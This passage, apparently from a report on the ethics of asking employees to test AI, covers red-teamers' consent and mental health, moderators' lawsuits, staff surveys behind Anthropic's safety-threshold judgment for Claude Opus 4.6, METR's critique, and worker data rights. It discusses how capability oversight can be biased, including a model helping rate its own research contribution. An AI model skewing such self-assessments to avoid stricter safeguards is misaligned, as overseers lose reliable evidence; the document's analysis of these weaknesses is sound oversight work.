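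The volunteers at DEF CON chose to be there. Employees have more job security than most outsiders, but Gillespie and colleagues write that employees "may not be in a position to refuse" a request. They offer no figures for this and complain that the public knows very little about how companies run their red teams.

Companies have been more open about looking after testers. OpenAI's 2024 account of its outside red-teaming stresses mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent, as Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) note in *When Testing AI Tests Us*. In a 2025 paper on testing 100 Microsoft products, the company's AI red team wrote that its members need ways to step away from disturbing material. An engineer who doesn't want the assignment at all also needs a promise that she can turn it down.

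Some employers give red-teaming to the people least able to refuse it. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. Three were engineers who doubled as red-teamers. One red team consisted of four part-time interns, and on another project six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers defending the system. An intern who hopes for a permanent job is badly placed to refuse the work, though 17 interviews can't show how common these arrangements are, in China or elsewhere.

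Dogfooding is usually much milder. An engineer at Anthropic who doesn't want to test a new feature of Claude Code can stop using it. That would change if the company judged staff by how much they used its AI, as some Meta employees allege their employer did when it chose whom to lay off.

### Two to four hours with Bard

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, unveiled the chatbot Bard in February 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Nine days later, in a leaked memo quoted by CMSWire, he asked all employees to spend two to four hours testing it and wrote that he would "appreciate" their help. Neowin reported two to four hours a day, but CMSWire and Business Insider described a total, which is more plausible for a company-wide request.

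Nobody reported a penalty for ignoring him. But Google had announced 12,000 job cuts less than four weeks earlier, and staff complained that the request added to their stress, according to *Leaked messages show Googlers are taking out their frustrations over layoffs* (Maxwell and Langley, 2023). Someone who feared a second round of cuts might well have wanted to look helpful. CNBC reported that the head of Google's search business also promised contributors a badge on their internal profiles. The badge was worth nothing, but it would have let a manager see who had joined in, much as the list of uploads did in Dublin.

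Even so, a reluctant employee lost very little by spending three paid hours asking a chatbot about things she knew. But if her manager didn't reduce her other work, she may have made up those hours in the evening, and then she was testing Bard for free. For a drive like this, making time for the testing within paid hours matters more than a consent form.

### Who reads the conversations?

Someone has to examine the results of a chatbot test, so testers' conversations are rarely private. According to CNBC, Google asked staff to rewrite Bard's bad answers on subjects they knew well, so they were supplying training examples as well as reporting faults. Some also vented to Bard about the layoffs, and may not have considered which colleagues could read what they wrote.

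An employee can agree to test a product without agreeing to every use the company might make of what she types. If Niamh tries an unreleased assistant by asking it to plan an imaginary conference, her employer can keep the transcript without harming anyone. But if she uses it at home, she might ask about a rash or a quarrel with her husband. The company should tell her beforehand who will read her questions and whether it will train on them, and let her test with invented problems instead of real ones.

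Red-teamers' transcripts pose a different problem. A tester who is good at her job leaves behind hundreds of pages in which she writes as a racist or a stalker, and if they leaked with her name attached, she could be mistaken for a bigot. In 2022 Anthropic published almost 39,000 of its crowdworkers' attacks for other researchers to study. This was useful to the field, and researchers don't need the testers' names. An employer rarely needs to keep names on the transcripts either, once it has paid the testers and asked any questions about what they found.

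### What does the work do to people?

Red-teamers ask for the harmful material they see, which is mostly not true of content moderators, who remove harmful posts from websites. Pendse and colleagues argue that this makes the work psychologically different, because people may feel guilty about what they helped to produce even though nobody was hurt. They point to research on American veterans, in which those who had killed someone had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder than others who had seen similar violence. They also cite an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual woman. The participants knew she wasn't real but still showed signs of stress, though less when they communicated with her only by text.

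Killing in a war is a very distant comparison. The study with the virtual woman is closer, but stress during an experiment is very different from lasting illness. Pendse and colleagues collected no new data.

*AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) reports a summer 2023 survey of 67 people who moderated, labelled or red-teamed content, and interviews with 22. One interviewee described reading white supremacist blogs to learn how the bloggers write, then bringing that language back to the team. Others reported guilt and intrusive thoughts outside working hours. Red-teamers could feel worse about themselves as they got better at the work, which is hard to foresee when accepting the job.

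The survey's averages are less alarming. Respondents rated their sleep between fair and good, and said that nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare, though people with longer exposure slept worse. But only nine of the 67 respondents did any red-teaming, and the survey probably missed anyone who had already quit because of the work. Anthropic's crowdworkers told the company that they felt positive about their red-teaming tasks. Many people seem to cope well and some don't, but nobody has good figures on how many do.

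The better figures come from content moderators. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) studied 166 moderators in countries including India and the Philippines, and a smaller group in the United States. In both groups, about 26% scored above the threshold for probable PTSD, and 42% to 49% scored above the threshold for depression. By comparison, about 4% of people who go through a potentially traumatic event develop PTSD. The American moderators were about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder as people who labelled data or did technical support. That estimate is very rough because the American sample had only 45 people in all.

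Other surveys of moderators give quite different numbers. Pendse and colleagues cite one in which 93% had moderate to severe distress, while Gauthier and colleagues cite another in which 53% reached a clinical level. The surveys may have used different thresholds.

It is unclear how much of this applies to red-teamers. Most people in Zhang and colleagues' survey worked with content for 30 to 40 hours a week, but the typical red-teamer did so for 15. Many moderators also see real crimes, while red-teamers see generated ones. Exposure is also only one factor. Gauthier and colleagues found more depression among moderators who thought their employer cared little about wellbeing. Depressed people may judge their employers more harshly, but support probably makes some difference.

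The content affects some testers more than others. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) reports psychological costs from a single session in which people tested a model for stereotypes about their own group. Suppose Niamh's employer wants to know whether its model produces racist caricatures. The Black engineer on her team might spot faults that everyone else would miss, so their manager has a good reason to ask the engineer to test it, but the possible psychological costs are a good reason for her to refuse. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees didn't want "a team full of white guys" testing a feature, but also worried about how repeated insults affect the people they describe.

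### Moved into the work

Henry Soto spent about two years in temporary jobs and interviews before he got a permanent post at Microsoft. In 2008, on a business trip to Canada, he learned by message that a reorganisation had moved him to a new Online Safety team, according to The Herald's *Ex-Microsoft worker says policing toxic images led to PTSD* (2017). He found out only later that the job meant studying images of child abuse, rape and murder all day and describing them on forms.

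Soto and a colleague, Greg Blauert, sued Microsoft in Washington state on 30 December 2016. They said nobody had warned them of the psychological danger and that they could not decline the assignment. Under company policy, Soto had to stay for a year and a half before he could request a transfer (Courthouse News' *Workers on Porn Detail Sue Microsoft for Injuries* describes the complaint). Both men developed PTSD. The state rejected their claims for compensation, in Soto's case because the law excluded mental conditions caused by stress. They therefore had to try to prove Microsoft had been negligent.

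Microsoft disagreed with their claims, saying that it took employees' health seriously and had robust wellness programmes, including an individual plan for each person doing the work. The outcome of the case doesn't seem to be widely known, so the men's account of their transfers remains an allegation.

If this account is accurate, Soto consented to little beyond a job at Microsoft. Refusing the transfer would have meant giving up the post he had spent two years trying to get. In Olsaretti's view, whether he accepted the transfer voluntarily depends on how bad losing that post would have been for him. But he didn't know what the team did, so his acceptance would have been poor evidence of consent even if he'd had other job offers.

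A defender of Microsoft could point out that Soto stayed for six years, long after he could have asked to leave. He was proud of the work, which helped the police break up criminal rings, and he told The Herald that he felt guilty about stopping. By then he may have been doing it willingly, but it was still making him ill.

A woman interviewed by Ren and colleagues described how one Chinese company reassigned the work of testing whether a model would produce pornography. The testers had mostly been men. Those who said they were uncomfortable moved to other work or left, and managers replaced them with women, whom they considered more "stable". She said that new female red-teamers were all assigned to this task. Only one interviewee gave this account, but it shows how a company can respect some people's refusals at other people's expense.

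### What consent adds to a duty of care

Suppose Niamh agrees, knowing exactly what is involved, to spend six months testing whether the image model will produce scenes of torture. The EU's 1989 directive on safety at work still makes her employer responsible for her health in every aspect of her work, and she can't sign that responsibility away. Her consent may therefore seem to add nothing.

Letting a tester decline topics makes use of knowledge that her employer lacks. People react very differently to the same material. A tester whose brother killed himself may shrug off racist jokes but be unable to bear conversations about suicide. Her employer could find this out by questioning her about her family and her health, but few people would welcome that, and information about health is special category data under the GDPR. If she can decline a topic without giving a reason, her employer doesn't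 need to ask these questions.

She needs a proper warning first. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees had expected "a really easy job". Another reported having known exactly what the work involved, but called the team's current job advertisement absurdly vague. A good warning covers the subjects, the likely hours and what the work has done to other people. It could come with a few mild examples and a trial week, because people are bad at predicting how they will react to something they have never seen.

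How much refusal a company should allow depends on why it hired the person. A professional red-teamer can't expect to keep her job if she refuses all red-teaming, though she can reasonably ask to avoid one or two subjects. An engineer hired to write code should be able to turn down the whole assignment and carry on with her previous work. When a company asks all its staff to take part, ignoring the email should be enough to decline. Gillespie and colleagues mention opt-outs and letting testers choose topics they can tolerate. Organisers have already used some of these measures with outsiders, so it would be strange to offer staff less.

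Refusals have drawbacks, as the women at the Chinese company found. A manager who allows them should keep checking who gets the worst subjects, and hire willing specialists if it is always the same two people. Automation may not solve the problem. *Locating Risk* (2025) notes that as companies automate routine labelling, people are left with more of the sensitive material.

Consent is a poor way to decide when somebody should stop. According to the Microsoft complaint, the more employees cared about saving children, the less able they were to recognise their own symptoms. Soto and Blauert wanted compulsory rotation out of the team and a psychologist with the authority to remove people. This would overrule employees who want to carry on, but employers do that with other hazards. A hospital doesn't let a radiographer volunteer for more than the permitted dose, however devoted she is to her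 patients. Nobody knows how much disturbing text is safe to read, so any limit on hours would be partly guesswork, and it would have to come with decent support.

Employees must also be able to leave the work safely. When Soto asked for a transfer in 2014, he had to apply for another job. His new desk was near his old team, whose members kept asking him for advice, and he began to get bad performance reviews. Blauert says that his own reviews criticised him for following the wellness plan Microsoft had recommended. An employer can avoid such problems by agreeing before a transfer that the employee may return to her earlier work, or something equivalent, whenever she likes. It shouldn't then compare her output with that of colleagues who never left. Her decision to stay each month would then be much better evidence of consent than the form she signed at the start.

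### When refusing ends the pay

A contractor can have all these rights on paper and still be unable to use them. Many are paid by the task or project, so someone who declines a subject may earn nothing until other work turns up. The company may also stop offering her work, which it can do without dismissing her.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 people in the United States who do data work for AI through contractors. Their median wage was $15 an hour. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, but only 30% of respondents said they were paid for waiting. Just 23% had health insurance from their employer. A union campaigning for these workers may hear most from the unhappy ones, but even if the true figures are somewhat better, a typical contract worker has far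 less room to refuse than a salaried engineer. She is much closer to the drug-trial participants whom Millum and Garnett describe as subjected to someone else's will.

The work can also end abruptly. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Contractors Hired To Humanise ChatGPT Were Caught Using AI* (September 2026) reported that contractors reviewing AI output for OpenAI had been fired or taken off projects for using AI tools. They were punished for breaking an explicit ban, not for refusing work. But a contractor who sees colleagues suddenly removed from a project will probably be more hesitant to ask to skip a topic.

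Contractors also often lack the support that employees get. Everyone in Zhang and colleagues' survey, most of whom were employees, said they had access to professional help, but an interviewee said that wellbeing sessions were "not for vendors". Confidentiality agreements make it harder for contractors to compare experiences or complain in public. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) adds that researchers have mostly studied full-time moderators with formal contracts, and know far less about how crowdworkers manage the risks.

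Some moderators who worked for contractors have sued and obtained settlements. Facebook agreed in 2020 to a $52 million settlement covering 10,000 people, or about $5,200 each before legal fees (Posgate, *Dallas Firm Reaches $52M Settlement for Facebook Workers Suffering From PTSD*, 2020). YouTube agreed to pay $4.3 million in 2022 (Tubefilter, 2022), and TikTok settled with a moderator on undisclosed terms in August 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *TikTok Settles Mental Harm Lawsuit From Content Moderator*, 2025). A settlement doesn't establish that a company was at fault, and none of these people were red-teamers.

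Giving employees a right to refuse could make contractors' position worse. If Niamh declines the torture scenes, her employer's cheapest option is to send them to an outside firm. Soto saw something like this when he visited the Philippines, where Microsoft had hired companies to help screen images. Workers there earned far less than he did and, he said, "were having the same issues I was having".

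The company commissioning the work can prevent some of this through its contract with the outside firm. It can pay for a fixed number of hours even if a worker declines a subject, require the firm to offer other tasks at the same rate, and give the firm's staff access to its own counselling. These terms would make red-teaming more expensive, but a contractor who could turn down torture scenes without losing pay would be about as free to refuse as Niamh.

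## How far can a company rely on what its own staff tell it about its models?

Suppose Niamh's manager asks her team for signed answers on whether a new coding assistant makes them faster. The assistant slows Niamh down, but her manager chose it, so she writes that it is a great help. She would have written the same if it were. Her answer is therefore weak evidence about the assistant, just as her upload was weak evidence about whether she wanted her face in a test set.

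A manager learns less from praise when engineers have to sign their names to it. Suppose 30% of engineers would praise a bad assistant if they could answer privately, 75% would praise it if they had to sign, and 90% would praise a good assistant either way. Private praise is then three times as likely when the assistant is good, which makes it useful evidence, but signed praise is only 1.2 times as likely.

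AI companies ask their staff similar questions about how much the models help them, and sometimes about whether a new model is becoming dangerous.

### Anthropic's study of its engineers

Anthropic recruited 132 people for its August 2025 survey in two ways. Posts on several internal Slack channels brought in 68 responses. The researchers also picked 20 teams from the organisation chart and directly messaged 207 people, 64 of whom responded. The researchers interviewed the first 53 people who came forward.

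The other 143 people evidently felt able to leave a colleague's message unanswered, which is reassuring about consent. A much smaller share of students refused the face-to-face requests in the phone experiments by Sommers and Bohns. But the 31% response rate is a reason for caution about the findings. Anthropic acknowledges in an appendix that people with strong opinions about Claude, good or bad, may have been more likely to respond. Interviewing the first people to come forward probably added to this problem, since they may also have been the keenest.

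The first item in Anthropic's published questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, is the respondent's name. Later items cover her team, how many people report to her and when she joined the company. Three requests for explanations are marked optional, but the name is not. The researchers may have wanted names to arrange interviews, but a separate sign-up form would have worked just as well. Removing the name alone wouldn't have made the survey anonymous, because a team and a start date are often enough to identify a person.

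According to the appendix, the responses "were not anonymous" and staff may have inflated their positive assessments of Claude. The appendix recommends collecting responses anonymously in future. It also warns that staff may have misremembered how they worked a year earlier, and Anthropic used those memories to calculate how much their productivity had grown.

Some questions could bias answers in either direction. One was how much of their work people could "fully delegate" to Claude, and more than half said 0–20%. An engineer who wants to look skilled with the new tools might give a high figure, while one who fears for her job might give a low one. If both kinds of engineer answered, their errors may partly have cancelled out, but nobody can tell from the published figures.

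One interviewee said that spending the day prompting Claude "is not very fun or fulfilling", and another felt they were coming to work each day to put themselves out of a job. These complaints are evidence that not everyone was flattering the company. Still, it may be easier to tell an employer that you miss writing code than that its main product doesn't work very well.

### What the transcripts add

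Anthropic compared the answers with 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. Between those months, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from about 10 to 21 in the average transcript, and people sent about a third fewer messages. This fits engineers' reports that they were delegating more.

The transcripts can't confirm the engineers' estimate that Claude made them 50% more productive, because Anthropic's sampling shows how the mix of work changed but not how much work people did. Another company record provides a better check, showing that engineers merged 67% more code changes per day when the engineering organisation adopted Claude Code. But this check is still rough, because a code change can be a new feature or a corrected typo.

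Anthropic's only statement bearing on consent is that it used a "privacy-preserving analysis tool". It doesn't say whether it asked staff for permission to study their transcripts, told them beforehand or let them opt out, though it may have done all three. A tool that hides individuals can spare an engineer some embarrassment, but it isn't a substitute for asking her permission. Anthropic also published a breakdown by team, and members of a small team are easier to identify there than in the full set of 200,000 transcripts.

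If nobody could opt out, the transcripts avoided the survey's selection problem. Freer consent can therefore produce a less representative sample. Meta's compulsory recording would have given it a more typical picture of office work than an opt-in could. Compulsion is much less useful for collecting opinions, because Niamh may not answer honestly when her company makes her fill in a questionnaire.

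### Sixteen people and a safety threshold

The stakes are higher when a company uses staff opinion to decide how dangerous a model is. One worry is that AI could automate AI research, so that models improve faster than people can make them safe. Anthropic has promised stricter safeguards for models that pass certain thresholds, and one threshold was the ability to do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company.

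AI companies publish a system card with each major model to describe its abilities and the tests they ran. Anthropic included a staff survey in the card for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The survey became much more important in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February. Anthropic's models were scoring near the top of most of the company's tests of independent work, so the tests could no longer rule much out, and Anthropic relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees.

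METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw the questions and described them in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The most important question asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 45% had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was zero, so all 16 respondents could have ticked it and still believed that the risk was serious.

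Five people initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic messaged them directly and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then concluded that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR therefore thought the conclusion was inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

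Anthropic was sensible to follow up, because people do misread survey questions, but it questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk. If five people misunderstood the threshold in one direction, some of the other eleven may have misunderstood it in the other. A check like this can only shift the result towards lower risk, however politely the company carries it out. METR found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

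The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. The safety level at issue was in the title, and respondents read in the opening line that their answers would be a main input in deciding whether the model had reached it. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered these problems minor and was more concerned about the 50% option and whether anyone can judge such things accurately.

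Sixteen is also a small sample. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 at random and all of them had said no straight away, up to one in six of their colleagues could have disagreed, at the usual 95% confidence level.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. But it thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate, and based its conclusion partly on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. So the staff may well have been right, but the survey alone was not enough to show that.

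### Why an employee might shade her answer

The 16 employees were identifiable, since Anthropic could message five of them about what they had said. An employee in that position may reconsider because the question was unclear or because she would rather not hold up a release, and she may not know which reason it was.

How frank employees are also depends on who they think will read their answers. In the 2025 study, the researchers wrote that they were discussing their findings with Anthropic's leadership, and they thanked co-founder Jack Clark, among others, for ideas or feedback. Executives may not have seen any answers with names attached, but a respondent who had just typed her name couldn't be sure of that.

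Many employees of AI companies own shares in them. Stricter safeguards cost money and can delay a product, so shareholders have a reason to judge the model less capable. But investors may pay more for a company whose models can nearly do a researcher's job. I can't predict the net effect, and the respondents probably couldn't either.

It is just as hard to tell whether loyalty leads staff to overstate or understate a model's safety. An employee who admires her colleagues may trust that the model they built is safe, while one who joined because she fears what AI could do may be quicker than most people to see danger in it.

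People can also be wrong without any pressure. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly chose which tasks experienced programmers could use AI for. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. Anonymity wouldn't have corrected that mistake. METR cites this trial as a reason to distrust surveys about AI's effect on people's own work.

Someone reading the form can't tell a truthful answer from a cautious one, but none of this proves that anyone at Anthropic answered dishonestly.

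### Can logs check what people say?

A company could rely less on staff opinion by measuring what staff do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) draws on both opinion and measurement. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its agents completed 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day.

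These figures depend on what OpenAI counts, though not on anyone's memory or courage. For its first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents often fail in ways that are hard to recognise, this method makes them look better than they are. Researchers may also have learned which tasks to give the agents, which would raise the success rate even if the agents hadn't improved.

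How much staff use AI is an even weaker guide to how useful it is. Grendel1209 (2026) pointed out in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's researchers were using far more AI and changing far more code than in July, while the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that more code need not speed up research by the same amount, though some of his colleagues disagree with his analysis. Suppose a researcher spends half her week writing code and half deciding what to try. Even if agents did all the coding instantly, deciding what to try would still take half a week, so her research could at most double in speed, however much code the agents produced.

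Staff can also change their behavior when they know someone is measuring it. If managers reward heavy use of AI, an engineer can leave four agents running overnight on something pointless. If she thinks usage figures affect layoffs, as the lawsuit against Meta alleges, she has an even stronger reason to inflate hers.

So people still have to interpret the logs. OpenAI interviewed researchers, who complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop", meaning careless machine-made output. The usage totals alone would not have shown this. The company also asked 101 people about a hypothetical trade, and the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Respondents risked nothing by answering this way, but their answers could hurt their colleagues if managers took them as advice on how many people a team could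 spare.

Anthropic has tried another approach, an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads. The Rundown AI reports that the figure was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February, and that some of the underlying ratings come from Claude. Unlike employees, Claude has no shares or promotion at stake, but having a model help rate its own contribution introduces a different possible bias.

### Who else could answer?

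Companies have good reason to ask their staff about a model before its release, because hardly anyone else has used it. Staff also know what a new researcher at Anthropic does all day better than an outside scientist would, even if she might be a better judge of research in general. If the company ignored its employees because they might be biased, it would lose some of the best-informed warnings it could get. Five of the 16 people in the Opus 4.6 survey did initially give an answer that Anthropic would have found inconvenient.

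Outsiders who investigate a company also depend on its staff. Between August and October 2026, a METR team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team examined internal performance data, computing power and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR called its access "unprecedented" in a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). An employee may speak more freely to someone with no influence over her pay. But Anthropic arranged the access, so it may have known whom METR was interviewing.

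The company can also limit what outsiders publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the earlier review of Opus 4.6, but it didn't, and it removed nothing.

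Even with these limits, the outside evaluators reached a less reassuring conclusion in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also from November. They agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic has moved away from asking whether a model could replace a junior colleague. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the policy in force since July sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has passed that point. Anthropic's own stock-market filing said that it "may imminently meet"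 the threshold. A measured rate is harder to argue down than five colleagues' opinions, but someone still has to choose the measurements and decide what caused the change.

### A survey that staff could answer honestly

METR suggested several changes to Anthropic's staff survey. Anthropic could offer an answer such as "very unlikely", meaning less than 1%, or let people enter any percentage. It could also survey more people, word the questions more neutrally, and report how long respondents had used the model. These changes would take almost no effort. Anthropic could also send everyone the same clarifying question, whatever they first answered, and publish the results from before and after the clarification.

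Dealing with the names requires a bigger change. Someone outside the company should collect the answers, as with the photographs in Dublin. An outside body could send each eligible employee a single-use link, ask for a broad role instead of a team and start date, and give the employer only the totals. It could send clarifying questions through the same link, so employees could explain odd answers anonymously. The contract should let the company remove trade secrets from the results but not block their release.

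This would help least with an unreleased model that few staff know well, which is where the company most needs it. If only 16 people know the model well, a single dissenting answer may start people guessing who gave it, and a written comment can reveal its author. An outside interviewer could speak to all 16 and report their reasons in her own words. They would have to trust her, and the company would have to accept not knowing who said what.

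Staff who answer anonymously can still be mistaken, so companies should also ask for predictions they can check. Anthropic's 2025 questionnaire asked staff how much of their work would involve Claude in twelve months, and how much of it they could fully delegate by then. Those twelve months ended in August 2026, so the company could compare the average forecast with what happened and give less weight to future forecasts if this one was badly wrong. Better still, it could repeat METR's experiment on its own staff by letting them use the newest model on some tasks, chosen at random, and timing the work. Engineers would need to know about the experiment and trust that nobody would use their individual times in performance reviews. Without that trust, the slower ones would have a reason to rush.

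## Can unions, works councils or new laws protect staff where individual consent fails?

Most of the safeguards that would help Niamh depend on her employer choosing to adopt them. She can't force it to on her own, but she and her colleagues might have more success together.

### Why a group can refuse

Niamh stands out if she alone refuses to upload, but not if all eight members of the team refuse, and the manager can hardly hold it against everyone. They can also send a representative, so that none of them has to say no to her own boss. A union or an elected council can pay an expert to find out what a recording tool collects. Meta's employees had to work that out for themselves. More than 1,800 of them signed a petition, but it did not oblige the company to negotiate.

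Collective bargaining can also deal with a problem that remains even when everybody consents freely. Suppose a company offers each of its 1,000 engineers €1,000 for recordings to train an agent. Each engineer's recordings make the agent slightly better at replacing them all, which costs every engineer €2 in expected future pay. Accepting therefore leaves an engineer €998 better off than refusing, whatever the others do. But if all 1,000 accept, each gains €1,000 and loses €2,000, so each ends up €1,000 worse off than if they had all refused. A union could refuse for everyone, or hold out for more than €2,000 each.

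However, the group's agreement isn't Niamh's consent. She may have voted against the people who signed it, or joined the company later. A collective agreement is more like a law that the staff help to write, so it matters what the agreement can impose on someone who disagrees.

### What German works councils control

In Germany, employees at a workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council. The Works Constitution Act gives the council a say over technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Courts apply this to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, and have applied it to a spreadsheet of attendance records.

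The employer can't introduce the technology without the works council's agreement. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board made up of equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides. If the employer goes ahead anyway, the council can ask a labour court to stop it. Council members can hold out against the employer because the law makes it very hard to dismiss them.

A tool like Meta's would need the council's agreement even if the employer promised not to use the records to judge performance, because the tool could still be used that way. The council wouldn't have to show that anyone felt pressured. But it doesn't have a complete veto, because the board can approve the tool with conditions, such as excluding private messages.

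The council's power is weaker over data that have nothing to do with monitoring. A regional labour court in Hesse held in December 2024 that data protection as such falls outside this right, according to *EuGH*, a German commentary by the law firm CMS. If Niamh worked in Berlin, her council might have no say over the use of her photographs, because an image model that draws faces doesn't monitor anyone. The council might have a better claim over the list that shows her manager who has uploaded photographs.

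The Hamburg labour court refused in January 2024 to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts. The company couldn't see what they typed, so it couldn't monitor them.

Fewer than half of Germany's private-sector employees have a works council. Niamh, in Dublin, has weaker rights. Irish law lets employees of companies with at least 50 staff ask for arrangements to inform and consult them, but consultation doesn't let them block a decision.

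### The council chairman who sued

In a German case, an employer and its works council agreed on using staff data to test software. The employer, K GmbH, kept its personnel records in an SAP program. In 2017 its corporate group adopted Workday, a cloud-based personnel system, and K GmbH copied real employee data to the parent company's server in the United States.

The works council had signed an agreement for the test phase. It allowed K GmbH to transfer a short list of details, including names, staff numbers, start dates and work email addresses, and prohibited using Workday for tasks such as appraisals during the test. K GmbH sent more than that. PwC's *Compensation for breach of GDPR in case of works agreement* mentions an employee's salary, home address, marital status, social security number and tax ID among the extra data. The employee, who chaired the works council, sued and argued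 that K GmbH could have tested Workday with dummy data, meaning records of people who don't exist.

Germany's Federal Labour Court asked the EU's Court of Justice how far an agreement between an employer and a works council could depart from the GDPR. German labour courts had mostly given the two sides some flexibility, according to CMS's *European Court of Justice*. In *MK v K GmbH* (2024), the Court of Justice ruled that they have no flexibility on the essentials. An agreement must respect the GDPR's general principles, have a legal basis under Article 6 and follow the rules on special category data. National courts must be able to review compliance in full, including whether the processing was necessary, and must disregard any terms that don't comply.

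The judges accepted that an employer and a works council usually know the workplace well. But they warned against compromises based on "economic or practical considerations" that would undermine employees' protection. So a works council can't trade away staff's data protection rights in return for, say, a promise of no layoffs.

This limit protects Niamh if she disagrees with her council, because a majority can't let her employer do what the GDPR forbids. It also weakens the council's bargaining position, because an employer will offer less for an agreement that a court may later disregard. The employer still needs the council's agreement to install monitoring technology, so the council keeps most of its influence where staff are least able to refuse individually.

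The Federal Labour Court decided the case in May 2025. According to the headnotes in Betriebs-Berater (2025), a German law journal, an employer's legitimate interests can sometimes justify testing software on real employees' data, but only if dummy data would not be enough. If an agreement gives a complete list of the data for a test, the employer normally can't claim that it needed other data. The council's list therefore helped its chairman considerably, because without it the two sides could have argued about whether the test required his marital status.

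If Irish regulators took the same view, the rule about dummy data would help Niamh even without a works council, because her employer could have used licensed photographs.

heise online's *Too much data in the cloud* reported that the chairman had demanded €3,000, but the court awarded him only €200 plus interest for losing control of his data. The Bundesarbeitsgericht's *8 AZR 209/21* also orders him to pay fourteen-fifteenths of the costs of both appeals and all the costs of the first trial, so he probably lost money overall. A large employer has little to fear from one such claim, but paying the same award to 10,000 employees would cost it €2 million.

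The court did not decide whether the agreement itself was lawful, because the chairman had stopped objecting to the transfer of the listed data. Many had hoped for a fundamental ruling on works agreements, according to Bird & Bird's *Germany*.

### What the flight attendants won from Google

Spirit's flight attendants had a union but could no longer strike, because the airline had shut down. They could still object in bankruptcy court, and did after Google won the auction for Spirit's data in August 2026. Sara Nelson, president of the Association of Flight Attendants, said, "We did not and do not consent."

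The union complained that the sale protected passengers much better than staff. According to AirlineGeeks' *Flight Attendants Oppose Sale of Spirit's Data to Google*, the sale excluded most customer data but not time cards, travel records or tax forms. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) noted in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers' Data. That Can't Fly* that the sale agreement discussed consumers' privacy but never mentioned employees' privacy.

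American bankruptcy law restricts sales of customers' personal information that would break a company's privacy policy, and provides for an ombudsman to advise the court about them. The law defines that information as what people supply to get a product or service, so it doesn't cover what employees supply by working.

The union wanted the court to exclude all flight attendants' data. It didn't get that. On 9 November it withdrew its objection, and other unions withdrew theirs, in return for these terms:

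- Google would not receive health records, alcohol and drug test results, safety and disciplinary records, or identification documents.
- The process for removing identifying details from the rest would be stricter than planned.
- An independent assessor, chosen in consultation with the unions, would check the result.
- Google would keep the data confidential, process them in a secure environment and not try to re-identify anyone.

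*Google agrees to additional privacy protections in Spirit Airlines data sale* (Shepardson, 2026) reported most of these terms. Google had accepted some of them before the unions settled. In August, Ars Technica's *Flight attendants freaked out that Google is buying tons of Spirit employee* (2026) reported that an ombudsman would oversee the removal of identifying details and that Google had promised never to intentionally re-identify people. The unions' main gains were the exclusion of some records and a checker they had helped to choose.

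These gains are worth having, and they seem to cover all of Spirit's employees, including office staff who had no union but probably wrote many of the emails. About 120 members of Congress had also criticised the sale, so the unions may not be the only reason for them.

Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November because, Smalley reported, the procedures for preparing the data complied with data protection law. He didn't need to find that anyone had consented. Experts quoted in Law360's *Union In Uncharted Territory With Spirit Data Deal Objection* had said the objection raised novel legal questions. Because the unions settled, workers who object to such a sale in future can't cite a ruling that staff may block it.

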